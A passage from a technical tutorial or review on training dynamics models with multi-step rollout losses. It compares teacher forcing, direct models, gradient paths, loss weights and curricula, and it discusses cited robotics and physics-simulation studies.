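$$p_{t+1}=0.9\,p_t+w^{(p)}_t,\qquad q_{t+1}=0.9\,(q_t-p_t^2)+w^{(q)}_t.$$

The three kinds of linear model were fitted to 200 datasets of 300 steps each, with horizons from 5 to 25. When the models received $p$, $q$, $p^2$ and a constant without sensor noise, one-step training had the lowest error and the direct model the highest. When they received only a noisy reading of $q$, the direct model had the lowest error and one-step training the highest. Both results match the linear theory.

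This is a mild test because the system becomes linear, on average, once $p^2$ is among the inputs. That avoids a problem with most nonlinear systems, where feeding an average back into the model during a rollout can bias later predictions. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be $-1$ or $1$, and the state after that is its square. The true value two steps ahead is always 1, but a model that predicts averages outputs 0 for the first step, squares it, and predicts 0 again. The two-step prediction is wrong even though the model is perfect at one step and the state is fully observed. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, notes that recursive forecasts from nonlinear models are biased even with unlimited data, and that forecasters often prefer direct models for this reason.

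Green and colleagues point out that a repeated one-step model may have less bias than a direct model when the models are nonlinear. The lower bias of direct linear models depends on their ability to represent everything a repeated one-step model can, which direct nonlinear models may lack. For example, if a one-step model contains the product of the last two readings, applying it twice produces squared and cubic terms that a direct model of the same form lacks, so repetition makes the model more expressive.

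In one experiment, two small neural networks forecast readings from a public electricity transformer dataset two steps ahead. The recursive network, trained on a two-step rollout loss, had lower error than the direct network, but its error varied more between training runs. Both networks were deliberately limited to two hidden units. A large direct network can represent the extra terms that come from applying a model recursively, so the recursive network's advantage probably shrinks at the sizes engineers normally use.

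The theorems of Somalwar and colleagues also assume a stable system, actions chosen at random, and a test under the same random actions. The last assumption fails when actions are planned. The theorems also don't cover models that take a history of observations as input, which is the usual first response to a hidden state. They are best read as showing which causes of error a multi-step objective can address. The size of the benefit in a neural dynamics model still has to be measured.

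### A checklist

1. Look for hidden state. Add a few earlier observations to the one-step model's input. If its error on held-out episodes falls, the latest observation was not the full state. Keep the extra history, and consider multi-step training for whatever error remains. The history length should be part of the comparison: *Toward optimal multistep forecasts in non-stationary autoregressions* (2009) shows that the best number of past readings and the choice between recursive and direct prediction have to be settled together.

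2. Work out where the noise enters. Disturbances to the system favour one-step training, and sensor noise favours multi-step training. Green and colleagues' formulas show why. For a state that decays at 0.9, going from one-step to two-step targets raises the contribution of process noise from 1 to 1.81 times its variance, but lowers that of sensor noise from 1.81 to 1.66 times. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* likewise reports that its loss was particularly useful on noisy observations.

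3. Compare the amount of data with the number of parameters. A rollout loss adds no parameters, so it is the safer choice when there are only a few independent episodes. A direct model needs enough data to estimate each horizon well.

4. Check how quickly disturbances die away. For a single variable with slope $g$, a small error in the slope grows by a factor of $hg^{h-1}$ after $h$ steps. At step 20 an error of 0.01 becomes 0.03 if $g=0.9$, but 1.2 if $g=1.1$. The theorems exclude unstable systems like the latter. *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (2025) cites econometric work that favours direct forecasts when a misspecified model meets data whose mean or variance drifts, but that is weak evidence about an unstable machine.

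5. Fix the horizon that the decision depends on. For the vessel it was five steps, and a two-step loss was not enough. Before changing the whole training procedure, fit a small direct model for that horizon alone and compare it with the one-step rollout on held-out episodes. If the direct model is clearly better, a multi-step objective is worth trying. If the two are equally accurate, more data or a better set of inputs will probably do more good.

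## Training a one-step model on its own rollouts

If a small direct model beats the one-step rollout on held-out episodes, an engineer can often close part of the gap by training the one-step model with a rollout loss. This changes only the training objective, so the model keeps the same inputs, outputs and set of parameters.

### The procedure

Training repeats the following steps many thousands of times.

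1. Pick a random segment of $M+N$ consecutive steps from one recorded episode. An episode of 1,000 steps contains 961 different segments of 40 steps.
2. Warm the model up on the first $M$ true states and their actions, or on a single true state if it has no memory.
3. Predict the next state, feed the prediction back in as the next input, and continue until there are $N$ predictions. The actions still come from the recording, because the recorded states show only what those actions did.
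4. Compare each prediction with the recorded state at the same time, weight the errors and add them up.
5. Compute the gradient of this sum by working backwards from the last prediction through all the earlier ones (backpropagation), and adjust the parameters to reduce it.

For a model without memory, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}w_k\,\big\|\hat x_{t+k}-x_{t+k}\big\|^2,\qquad \hat x_{t+k}=\hat f_\theta(\hat x_{t+k-1},a_{t+k-1}),\qquad \hat x_t=x_t,$$

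where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $w_k$ for the weight on the error $k$ steps ahead. With $N=1$ this is ordinary teacher forcing.

Training on rollouts is more computationally demanding than teacher forcing. The $N$ predictions have to run in order, and the computer must keep the intermediate results of all of them for the backward pass. Under teacher forcing, every input is known in advance, so many architectures can process a whole segment in parallel.

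### What the second step adds to the gradient

The parameters affect a prediction in two ways. They determine how the model maps its input to its output, and they also helped to produce that input. Differentiating the rollout gives one term for each:

$$\frac{d\hat x_{t+k}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial \hat f_\theta}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\hat f_\theta}{\partial x}\,\frac{d\hat x_{t+k-1}}{d\theta},$$

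with both partial derivatives taken at the predicted input $\hat x_{t+k-1}$. Under teacher forcing the second term is zero, because a recorded input does not depend on the parameters.

The vessel from the previous section shows the effect with a single parameter, the slope $g$. After a reading of 10, the next reading averages 7.2 and the one after that 6.48. With equal weights, the two-step loss and its derivative are

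$$L(g)=(10g-7.2)^2+(10g^2-6.48)^2,$$

$$L'(g)=20\,(10g-7.2)+40g\,(10g^2-6.48).$$

One-step training uses only the first term and stops at $g=0.72$, where that term is zero. At that slope the model's two-step prediction is 5.18, which is 1.30 too low, so the second term contributes $-37.3$ and gradient descent raises the slope. Half of that contribution comes from using $g$ in the second step, and half from its effect on the first prediction. As the slope rises, the first term becomes positive. The two terms cancel at a slope of about 0.78, where each has a magnitude of about 12.

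The loss is harder to minimise because the two-step prediction depends on $g^2$. A slope of $-0.8$ therefore fits the second reading exactly as well as $0.8$ does, and only the first term of the loss distinguishes them. In a noise-free example from *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, where the true slope is 0.78, a false minimum appears at a negative slope once the first term has less than about 23% of the weight. In longer rollouts, repeated multiplication by $\partial\hat f_\theta/\partial x$ can also make gradients explode or vanish.

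### Earlier versions of the loss

The idea is much older than neural dynamics models. In system identification, the branch of control engineering that fits models to measurements, engineers distinguish one-step prediction error from simulation error. They compute simulation error by running the model through a whole recording, using only the starting state and the recorded inputs, and comparing the simulated output with the measured one. Minimising simulation error means using a rollout loss with $N$ equal to the length of the recording.

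Abbeel and Ng's lagged-error criterion of 2005 is a shorter version for reinforcement learning. From every starting point in the data, it sums the squared errors at each lag from 1 to a chosen horizon. Abbeel, Ganapathi and Ng applied multi-step fitting to helicopters in the same year. As *A Multi-step Loss Function* points out, their method treats the intermediate predictions as if they did not depend on the parameters. That removes the second term from the general derivative above, so the method no longer minimises its stated loss. The effect is small for the vessel, where it halves the second step's contribution to the gradient and moves the balance point from 0.78 to 0.77.

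Later work with neural networks kept the full gradient and usually gave every step the same weight. Several groups found that this helped only for rollouts of two to five steps.

### Weighted losses and noisy observations

*A Multi-step Loss Function* attributes the problem to weighting every step equally. Error tends to grow along a rollout, so the last few steps can dominate an unweighted sum. The paper instead sets the weight $w_k$ proportional to $\beta^k$, so $\beta=0.5$ halves the weight with each step and $\beta=2$ doubles it.

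The paper's case for multi-step training rests on sensor noise, and a scalar example explains why. Suppose the current state $s$ is known exactly, the next state is $\theta s$, the one after is $\theta^2 s$, and each reading carries independent noise. The first reading alone gives an estimate of $\theta$, and the second reading is a further measurement of the same number. If the noise is small, the equally weighted two-step loss yields an estimate whose variance is

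$$\frac{1}{1+4\theta^2}$$

times that of the one-step estimate. At $\theta=0.9$ this is 24%, and at $\theta=0.3$ it is 74%, so the second reading is worth most when the state decays slowly. The paper's simulations agree that equal weights reduce variance, with little added bias.

One-step training can also use the second reading, by adding the pair that runs from the first reading to the second. In the paper, this lowered the variance, though less than the two-step loss did, and introduced a bias because the input was now a noisy reading. In real data the first state is noisy too, so a rollout loss does not avoid that bias entirely.

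The main experiments use identical networks trained on eight datasets from three simulated systems: a cart that swings up a pole (Cartpole), a swimming snake and a two-legged runner (Halfcheetah). The table gives the mean R2 over horizons 1 to 100, first for one-step training and then for the ten-step loss. Noise is a percentage of the range of the states. "Replay" datasets record an agent's entire training, and the agent that produced the first Cartpole replay set never learned a stable policy.

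| Dataset | No noise | 1% noise | 2% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, random actions | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.86 → 0.95 | 0.51 → 0.84 |
| Cartpole, unstable replay | 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.43 → 0.46 |
| Cartpole, full replay | 0.71 → 0.88 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Swimmer, random actions | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.87 → 0.89 |
| Swimmer, unstable replay | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.85 → 0.88 |
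| Halfcheetah, random actions | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Halfcheetah, half-trained policy | 0.52 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.70 |
| Halfcheetah, replay | 0.54 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.69 → 0.75 |

The first row supports the paper's conclusion that noise makes the multi-step loss more useful, with its gain rising from 0.01 to 0.33 as the noise increases. The other rows don't show this pattern. Averaged over all eight datasets, the gain is 0.10 without noise, 0.04 at 1% and 0.06 at 2%, and more than half of the total at 2% comes from the first row. The paper's conclusion is based mainly on relative improvements over 50 steps, and the same absolute gain is a larger percentage when the baseline has dropped. The multi-step models also got the best of ten values of $\beta$, while the one-step model had no such setting to tune, so I'd give little weight to differences of 0.01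 or 0.02.

In the lower half of the table, adding 1% noise surprisingly improved the one-step model on three datasets, in one case from 0.61 to 0.87. These are mostly the same datasets where the ten-step loss helped without noise. A likely explanation is that networks trained on clean inputs are too sensitive to small input errors, and that training on noisy readings or on the model's own predictions reduces this sensitivity. If so, much of the ten-step loss's benefit is regularisation. The chosen weights are consistent with this, since they put the average weighted step between the second and third even with a nominal horizon of ten steps.

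Better prediction did little to improve control. The paper trained a policy on the unstable Cartpole replay data using 100-step rollouts, then used the policy to propose action sequences for a planner. The one-step model already earned a return near 700, and 800 counts as solving the task. Models trained with two-step and four-step losses did marginally better. The model trained with the ten-step loss did worse than the one-step model, although that loss had raised R2 on the dataset from 0.81 to 0.93. Equal weights matched the tuned ones at two and four steps and beat them at ten, which weakens the claim that equal weights were the problem.

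With 1% noise, returns fell sharply for every model, and the multi-step models selected by R2 gave no improvement. Only a ten-step loss whose weights the researchers had tuned directly on return gave a slight improvement. The evidence on return therefore supports the finding that one-step models are strong baselines in deterministic systems, though only on one task. There is less support for the abstract's suggestion that multi-step models would be better under noise.

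### The Robotic World Model

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, applied a longer rollout loss to walking robots. Their model is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a compact recurrent network. It receives 32 true steps of sensor readings and actions (0.64 seconds at 50 steps per second), then predicts the next 8 steps (0.16 seconds) from its own outputs. The loss gives later steps less weight. At each step, the model outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and its next input is a random sample from the distribution they define. Li and colleagues compute each sample as the mean plus the standard deviation times an independent random number, so that the gradient can pass through it.

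The network also predicts quantities missing from its input, such as which of the robot's knees and feet are touching the ground. The same loss includes the errors in these predictions at every step. Contact abruptly changes the forces on the robot, so a memory that tracks contact should also improve the motion forecasts.

Across manipulation and walking tasks, the rollout-trained GRU had lower long-horizon error than a plain feedforward network, a transformer and a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the architecture behind Dreamer. The competing models were trained with teacher forcing, so they differed from the GRU in both architecture and training loss. However, the same GRU did much worse with teacher forcing, and an RSSM trained on rollouts roughly matched the rollout-trained GRU. These results suggest that the loss was the main cause of the difference. Training transformers on rollouts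 ran into GPU memory limits.

Li and colleagues then trained walking policies entirely inside the learned model, over more than a hundred predicted steps at a time, and ran them without further training on two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. In their comparison, this method and training a policy directly in a physics simulator both produced a tracking reward of 0.90 on the real robot, but the learned model needed 6 million recorded transitions and the simulator-trained policy needed 250 million. The 6 million transitions came from a simulator too, so the experiment does not show that a robot could collect enough data by itself.

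Early in training, the policy exploited the model's overly optimistic predictions, so predicted reward exceeded real reward before the two converged. The two comparison methods, Dreamer and a gradient-based method called SHAC, failed to produce a usable policy. They differ from the Robotic World Model in more than the loss, so their failure is weak evidence of how much the rollout loss contributed to control.

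### An independent test on held-out episodes

The original paper reports the advantage over teacher forcing mainly in plots. Singh found one pair of numbers in an ablation figure, an error of 3.99 with one-step training and 0.47 with eight-step rollouts, but he could not find which data or horizon they were for. His reproduction supplies the missing details. Before training, he checked that his rebuilt model gave exactly the same losses and gradients as the released code.

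He then trained both versions with three random seeds, holding out two of the ten episodes at a time. At 368 steps, the relative L1 error of the teacher-forced models was 5.9 times that of the rollout-trained ones. The difference was 2.2 (95% interval 1.4 to 3.5), which implies errors of roughly 2.7 and 0.45. The rollout-trained models had lower error on all ten episodes. If the two methods were equally accurate, the chance of one method having lower error on all ten would be about 1 in 500.

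The factor of 5.9 somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the teacher-forced model did worse than the mean baseline. On the first pair of held-out episodes, the rollout-trained model had an nRMSE of 0.54, against 0.94 for the mean, so it had predictive skill more than seven seconds ahead. But its typical error was about half the normal spread of the states, which would be far too coarse for checking a tight limit.

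At a single step, the teacher-forced models instead had lower error, by 0.009 on 300 short windows. This is expected, since they train on exactly that target, but the difference is small and they did better in only six of the ten episodes. Rollout training's advantage was weakest within the eight steps that its loss covers and grew with the horizon after that.

A plausible explanation for why training on 8 steps helps at step 368, which Singh did not test, is that the loss penalises the rate at which errors grow. An error that grows by 5% per step is about 1.5 times as large after 8 steps, enough to affect the loss. After 368 steps, the same rate would multiply it more than ten million times. If training on the short rollout makes errors shrink at each step instead, they would no longer build up over the long one.

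His comparison of architectures gives less support to the idea that the loss is enough. The table shows nRMSE at 368 steps on the first held-out pair.

| Architecture | Teacher forcing | Rollout loss |
|---|---|---|
| GRU (Robotic World Model) | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| Feedforward network | diverged | 1.4 |
| Transformer | diverged | 2.0 |
| RSSM | 5.4 | diverged |

Rollout training stopped the feedforward network and the transformer from diverging, but neither did better than predicting the mean. It made the RSSM worse, contrary to what Li and colleagues had found, though Singh says his implementation of the RSSM may be at fault. None of these competing models had been tuned, and the comparison is based on four independent trajectories. When Singh gave the transformer the same number of parameters as the GRU, it did worse than the GRU on only two of the four.

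The reproduction covers one robot walking with one gait on flat ground, and its single dataset is about 0.13% of the size of the original's. Singh did not train a policy. The result is good evidence that a loss over short rollouts can improve long predictions under recorded actions, but it does not show what happens under actions chosen by a planner.

### Adding a rollout loss to teacher forcing

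The two losses can also be used together. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does this for a robot arm that works from camera images. An encoder turns each image into a latent state, a long list of numbers that summarises it, and the dynamics model predicts the next latent state. For a segment of $T$ images with latent states $z_1,\dots,z_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\gamma_{\text{tf}}\,\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\big\|\hat z_{k+1}-z_{k+1}\big\|_1+\gamma_{\text{roll}}\sum_{j=2}^{T-1}\big\|\tilde z_{j+1}-z_{j+1}\big\|_1.$$

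Here $\hat z$ is a prediction from true latent states, and $\tilde z$ is a prediction from a rollout that starts at $z_1$. The first sum keeps the model accurate from every recorded state, including those that the rollout has drifted away from. The second sum trains it to predict from its own outputs.

Both coefficients are 1 for the arm, but as the formula is written, the rollout part would contribute 14 times as much as the first part if all the errors were the same size. With 16 images per segment, the first part is an average over 15 predictions, while the rollout part is a sum over 14. Anyone reusing the coefficients should first check whether each part is a sum or a mean.

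If the encoder trains together with the dynamics model, the two can reach zero loss by mapping every image to the same latent state, a risk that doesn't arise when predicting measured states. The arm's encoder was pretrained and frozen, so this could not happen. In the same paper's maze task, the encoder trained with the model, and the loss needed extra terms to prevent this collapse.

The paper trains a fine-grained and a coarse dynamics model for each of three tasks, and only one of the six, the fine-grained arm model, uses the combined loss. The coarse arm model and both models for a pushing task use teacher forcing alone, and the two maze models use only rollouts. The ablations vary the model's size, the spacing of the coarse steps and how the model encodes actions. None of them removes the rollout term, so the paper offers no evidence of what that term adds.

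Two of its results are indirectly relevant to the question. The fine-grained arm model lost accuracy as its rollouts lengthened, even though it was trained on 15-step segments. It was more accurate than the coarse model up to one second ahead, but beyond a second and a half, a single coarse step had lower error than a chain of up to 16 fine steps.

The other result concerns control. The arm never succeeded in picking up an object and placing it elsewhere when the planner used the fine-grained model alone. When the researchers supplied an image of the grasp as an intermediate goal, the arm succeeded in 80% of trials with the same model, so the model's predictions were already good enough. The planner had failed because it always moved the arm towards the position shown in the final image, but the arm first had to move away from that position to pick up the object.

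## Choosing rollout length, loss weights and gradient path

Training with a rollout loss requires four choices: the number of steps, the gradient's path back through them, the inputs the model receives at each step, and the weight on each step's error. Poor choices can make a rollout-trained model worse than a one-step model, and each tends to produce a recognisable pattern in the error curve.

### Rollout length

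The gradient of the loss contains a product of Jacobians. The Jacobian $J_i$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input state, taken at the $i$-th predicted state. It gives the effect of a small change in one state on the next, and for a single variable it is just the slope. Substituting the derivative from the previous section into itself gives

$$\frac{d\hat x_{t+k}}{d\theta}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(J_{k-1}J_{k-2}\cdots J_{j}\big)\,\frac{\partial\hat f_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big|_{\hat x_{t+j-1}}.$$

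Each term carries the effect of one earlier prediction on the error at step $k$. If the slope is 0.8 throughout, an effect shrinks to $0.8^{20}\approx0.012$ of its size over 20 steps, so late errors barely affect how training adjusts early predictions. If the slope is 1.2, the factor is about 38, and a few segments can dominate the update. Engineers often clip the gradient, scaling it down whenever it exceeds a set size. Clipping limits the size of the update, but the exploding terms still determine its direction.

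A longer rollout exposes the model to more of its own errors but makes optimisation harder. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained recurrent models on about 6 million simulated transitions from the four-legged robot ANYmal D. On 32-step forecasts, models trained on 8 steps had an error of 0.274, compared with 0.314 for models trained on 32 steps. The 32-step loss covers the same steps as this test, so the higher error probably came from the optimisation. On 160-step forecasts, the 8-step models had the higher error, 0.458 compared with 0.429, but that gap is not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.021 among the three 32-step runs.

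Short rollouts also did well in *World Models as Group Actions* (2026), which trains a model so that its predictions for successive movements combine consistently. Trajectory errors over 64 frames were 1.35, 1.28 and 1.29 for maximum spans of 2, 4 and 6 steps. The spread around each figure is more than 0.8, so the benefit of going beyond two steps is uncertain, and there is no sign of further benefit beyond four.

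If the training rollout is too short, error stays low up to about the training length and then climbs steeply. If it is too long, the model has higher error in the first few steps than one trained on shorter rollouts.

### Chaotic systems and generalised teacher forcing

In a chaotic system, a small gap between trajectories grows by a factor of about $e^{\lambda k}$ over $k$ steps, where the largest Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the average rate of separation. The product of Jacobians that determines this growth also appears in the gradient. Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* that a model that reproduces the chaos must therefore have exploding gradients over long rollouts. An architecture that prevents exploding gradients cannot produce chaotic dynamics.

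Squared error also limits how long rollouts should be. Once the future is no longer predictable, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average state. A loss over very long rollouts can therefore favor a model that damps the motion it predicts, which is dangerous near a safety limit because the model then underpredicts the peaks.

Hess and colleagues keep the gradient under control by pulling each predicted state part of the way back to the recorded one before using it as the next input:

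$$\tilde x_{t+k}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat x_{t+k}+\alpha\,x_{t+k}.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives an ordinary rollout, and $\alpha=1$ gives teacher forcing. If the model predicts 10, the recorded value is 9.4 and $\alpha$ is 1/6, the next input is 9.9. Mixing in the recorded value also multiplies every Jacobian by $1-\alpha$. A slope of 1.2 would normally produce 38-fold growth over 20 steps, but with $\alpha=1/6$ the factor per step is 1 and there is no growth.

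In general, setting $\alpha=1-1/\sigma_{\max}$ prevents gradients from exploding, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which any of the model's Jacobians can stretch a vector, but it makes them vanish faster in directions that already shrink. For a slope of 0.8, an $\alpha$ of 1/6 lowers the 20-step factor from 0.012 to 0.0003. Hess and colleagues found this $\alpha$ higher than necessary in practice. Their adaptive version starts at $\alpha=1$ and lowers it during training, but never below an estimate based on the average growth along recorded trajectories. A simpler option is to try several fixed values, as *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems* (2025) does with six values from 0 to 0.5.

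The researchers compared generalised forcing with sparse teacher forcing, which lets the model run freely but resets it to the true state at fixed intervals. On recordings of human brain activity from 64 electrodes, generalised forcing reproduced the long-run pattern of states far better, with a mismatch score of 2.1 against 14 for the same network under sparse forcing. But its squared error over 20-step predictions was higher, at 0.55 against 0.25. On heart recordings, generalised forcing did better on both measures. The comparison somewhat favours generalised forcing, because the researchers tuned its $\alpha$ but set the reset interval for sparse forcing by a formula.

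A planner needs accurate predictions for the next few dozen steps, so the brain-recording results are a reason not to choose $\alpha$ by long-run statistics. The method also gave smaller gains with another network design whose internal states did not correspond one-to-one with the observations. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) notes that forcing changes the dynamics during training, so the final test must use free rollouts, with $\alpha=0$.

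### The gradient path

Full backpropagation includes every term in the sum above. Truncated backpropagation runs the same rollout but stops the gradient after a fixed number of steps. With a slope of 1.2, truncating after five steps limits the growth factor to 2.5 instead of 38, but the gradient then omits any effect a mistake has more than five steps later. The shortest gradient path, which Abbeel, Ganapathi and Ng used to model helicopters, treats every predicted input as fixed.

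*Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares one-step training, rollouts with fixed inputs and rollouts with full gradients. Most of the experiments concern fluid flows and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test problem. In the main comparison, a network corrects the output of a numerical solver that takes little compute at every step. Rollouts with fixed inputs cut error by an average of 33% compared with one-step training, and full gradients cut it by a further 15%. The paper also gives the full-gradient advantage over one-step training as 92%. The figures agree if the 15% means percentage points and the 92% means that one-step error was 1.92 times as large as full-gradient error.

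Networks that predict the next state without a solver are closer to the dynamics models used in planning. In these networks, rollouts that treated earlier predictions as fixed inputs reduced error by 41%, and full gradients improved on that by a further 30%, although fixed inputs did better for small networks. Much of the gain therefore comes from training the model on its own predictions, which is useful when part of the model is a simulator that gradients cannot pass through.

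The usable rollout length depends on the gradient path. List and colleagues continued training one pretrained model of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system with different rollout lengths. Error rose rapidly beyond 6 steps with fixed inputs, but training with full gradients broke down only beyond 18 steps. The system's chaotic timescale, $1/\lambda$, is about 12 steps.

The number of dropped terms helps explain the earlier failure. Over $m$ steps, the fixed-input gradient keeps $m$ terms and drops $m(m-1)/2$. It drops 1 of 3 terms at two steps but 15 of 21 at six, so the update may no longer reduce the loss. The timescale is a poor guide early in training, when the model's dynamics can be much more unstable than the real system's.

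Full gradients don't always take much longer to train than fixed inputs. Training one network on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system took 34 minutes with single steps, 84 with fixed inputs and 87 with full gradients. For a turbulent flow, the times were 3.6, 10 and 16 hours. Memory may be the stronger reason to cut the gradient path, since with fixed inputs the computer can finish each step's backward pass before starting the next step.

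### The pushforward trick

Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022), in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, use a particularly short gradient path for models of partial differential equations. Their pushforward trick adds a second term to the one-step loss. For this term, the model predicts one step from a true state, then predicts again from its own output, and the gradient passes through only the second prediction. The first prediction gives the second a realistically disturbed input. *Scalable Transformer for PDE Surrogate Modeling* (2023) adopts the trick as an alternative that requires much less computation than full rollout training.

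On a fluid equation that forms shock waves, models trained with this method stayed close to the true solution much longer than models trained without it, and longer than models trained on the same two steps with full gradients. Brandstetter and colleagues are not sure why cutting the gradient helps, but they suggest that full gradients train the first prediction to make the disturbance small, which defeats its purpose.

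This seems to contradict List and colleagues, who got the best results with full gradients. In their ablation, excluding the first step from the loss and the gradient helped slightly when they started training directly with six-step rollouts, but full gradients did best when they trained the model on single steps first. Cutting the gradient may therefore mainly protect a model that is still inaccurate. They also tried dividing the gradient path into two or three sections and found no real benefit, but gradients probably explode little over six steps, so this result is weak evidence about truncation in rollouts of 50 steps.

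### Choosing the inputs

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling in 2015 for networks that generate sequences such as sentences. At each training step, the network's input is either the true previous word or the network's own prediction of it, chosen at random. The probability of using the prediction increases as training proceeds.

In the same year, Huszár argued in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that this objective is inconsistent. Even with unlimited data and a model class that contains the true model, that model does not always have the lowest loss, because the sampled input and the recorded target can belong to different histories.

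A linear example shows the effect. Suppose a state decays with slope $a$, and a share $u$ of its variance comes from a disturbance that nobody could have predicted. The model knows the right distribution and draws a random state from it, but the disturbance in its draw is unrelated to the one in the recording. If the model receives its own draw with probability $p$ and otherwise the true state, least squares gives the slope

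$$g=a(1-pu).$$

With $a=0.9$, $u=0.2$ and only sampled inputs, the slope is 0.72, the same slope that sensor noise produced for the vessel. If the state is entirely unpredictable ($u=1$), the slope is zero and the model learns to ignore its input.

Feeding back the average prediction instead of a random draw removes the bias in this example. Huszár's objection therefore applies less to deterministic dynamics models than to text generators. The Robotic World Model feeds back random samples, so it could have a similar bias, though the bias should be small if the predicted noise is small. Training on predicted states can cause other failures, including collapse, even without random sampling.

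Professor forcing (Lamb et al., 2016) aims to reduce the gap between training and free running. It runs a recurrent network once with true inputs and once with its own outputs, and trains a second network to tell the two runs apart from their internal states and outputs. The recurrent network learns to make the runs indistinguishable. This avoids pairing a sampled state with an unrelated target, but adds an adversarial training problem. In control, the second network would also need the actions as input, because otherwise it could accept realistic motion that doesn't depend on them.

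Adding random noise to the true inputs takes much less compute because it needs no rollout. The target is still the true next state, so the model learns to bring small errors back towards the recorded trajectory. Too much noise flattens the fitted slope, as sensor noise did for the vessel, but noise with 1% of the state's variance lowers the slope by only about 1%.

Random noise also lacks the structure of real prediction errors, which tend to repeat in the same directions. Brandstetter and colleagues found that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 made rollouts more stable but less accurate, and in their survival test it did worse than no noise. *BubbleML* (2023), a set of fluid and heat-transfer benchmarks, uses the pushforward trick on some training iterations and adds the same level of noise on the others.

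### Loss weights

Equal weights are a sensible default for rollouts of two to four steps. For longer rollouts, the decay rate of the weights can be based on how fast error grows. If error grows by 10% per step, squared error grows by 21%, so weighting step $k$ by $\beta^k$ with $\beta=1/1.21\approx0.83$ makes every step contribute equally to the loss.

A small $\beta$ gives the later steps almost no weight. In *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, the best $\beta$ for the ten-step loss averaged between 0.46 and 0.55 at all six noise levels. At $\beta=0.5$, the first three steps carry almost 88% of the weight and the tenth carries 0.1%, so a four-step loss would give nearly the same training signal for less than half the computation. The paper concludes that $\beta$ should increase with noise, but the best $\beta$ for the ten-step loss hardly changed. For the two-step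 loss, it varied erratically, from 0.81 without noise to 0.56 at 1% noise and 1.33 at 5%.

The model can also learn the weights. If they were free, it would put all the weight on the easiest step, so the loss needs a penalty:

$$\sum_k\Big(\frac{e_k^2}{2s_k^2}+\log s_k\Big),$$

where $e_k$ is the typical error at step $k$ and $s_k$ is a learned scale. The minimum is at $s_k=e_k$, where every step contributes the same amount. Learned weights of this kind thus adjust automatically to the growth of error. They also give less weight to whatever the model predicts badly, which may be the very step at which a plan comes closest to its limit. Whichever weights the engineer uses, it is safer to choose between them by held-out error at the horizon that matters for the decision.

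### Lengthening the rollout during training

Early in training, a model predicts poorly, and a long rollout produces extreme states and misleading gradients. Most curricula therefore start with one step. List and colleagues trained their turbulence model on 1, then 2, then 4 steps, cutting the initial learning rate tenfold at each stage. Starting with long rollouts gave worse results, and training without lowering the learning rate made models less accurate, especially large models. *BubbleML* applies the pushforward trick with a probability equal to the fraction of training completed, because using it at every iteration failed.

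Zymla and colleagues let the model's uncertainty set the rollout length. Five output heads each predict the next state, and the rollout ends when their predictions differ by more than a threshold, with a minimum of four steps. The error over 32 steps was 0.288, slightly worse than with fixed 8-step training, but the error over 160 steps was the lowest, at 0.389. The method also used 72% fewer rollout steps in training than the fixed 32-step method.

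Based on the reported totals, the adaptive rollouts averaged only about six steps after the warm-up, so greater average length does not explain their advantage over fixed 8-step rollouts. The advantage may have come from the mixture of lengths, or from reaching longer rollouts late in training. The comparison did not include a simple schedule that lengthens rollouts at set times, so it is unclear whether the uncertainty estimate is necessary.

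A curriculum probably matters less for a model that already predicts well. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to refine a pretrained video model, and including later rollout positions in training barely changed standard image-quality scores. Instead of a curriculum, *DREAMSTEER* (2026) alternates between one-step and four-step losses, which keeps some training on true states throughout.

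A reasonable first attempt is to train on single steps until held-out error levels off, then continue with rollouts of 2, 4 and 8 steps, using gradients through the full rollout and lowering the learning rate at each stage. Plotting the error curve after every stage shows when a longer rollout stops helping. Recording the size of the gradient from each step's loss also helps, because vanishing gradients and loss weights that decay too fast can't be told apart from the error curve alone.

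| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Error climbs steeply soon after the training length | Rollout too short | Lengthen it in stages, or mix lengths |
| Error is higher than the one-step model's from the first steps | Late steps dominate the loss, or input noise is too strong | Lower $\beta$, add a one-step loss, or reduce the noise |
| Training loss jumps or becomes infinite | Exploding gradients | Lower the learning rate, shorten the rollout, or pull predictions towards true states |
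| A longer rollout changes nothing | Vanishing gradients, or weights that decay too fast | Check the gradient from each step, then raise $\beta$ or reduce $\alpha$ |
| Error worsens with length when predicted inputs are fixed | Too many missing gradient terms | Use only a few steps, or full gradients |
| Predicted motion is too small and misses the peaks | Unpredictable targets, random draws as inputs, or too much noise | Shorten the rollout, feed back average predictions, or reduce the noise |
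| Results vary widely between training runs | Long rollouts began too early | Pretrain on single steps |

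## Teaching a model to correct its own predicted states

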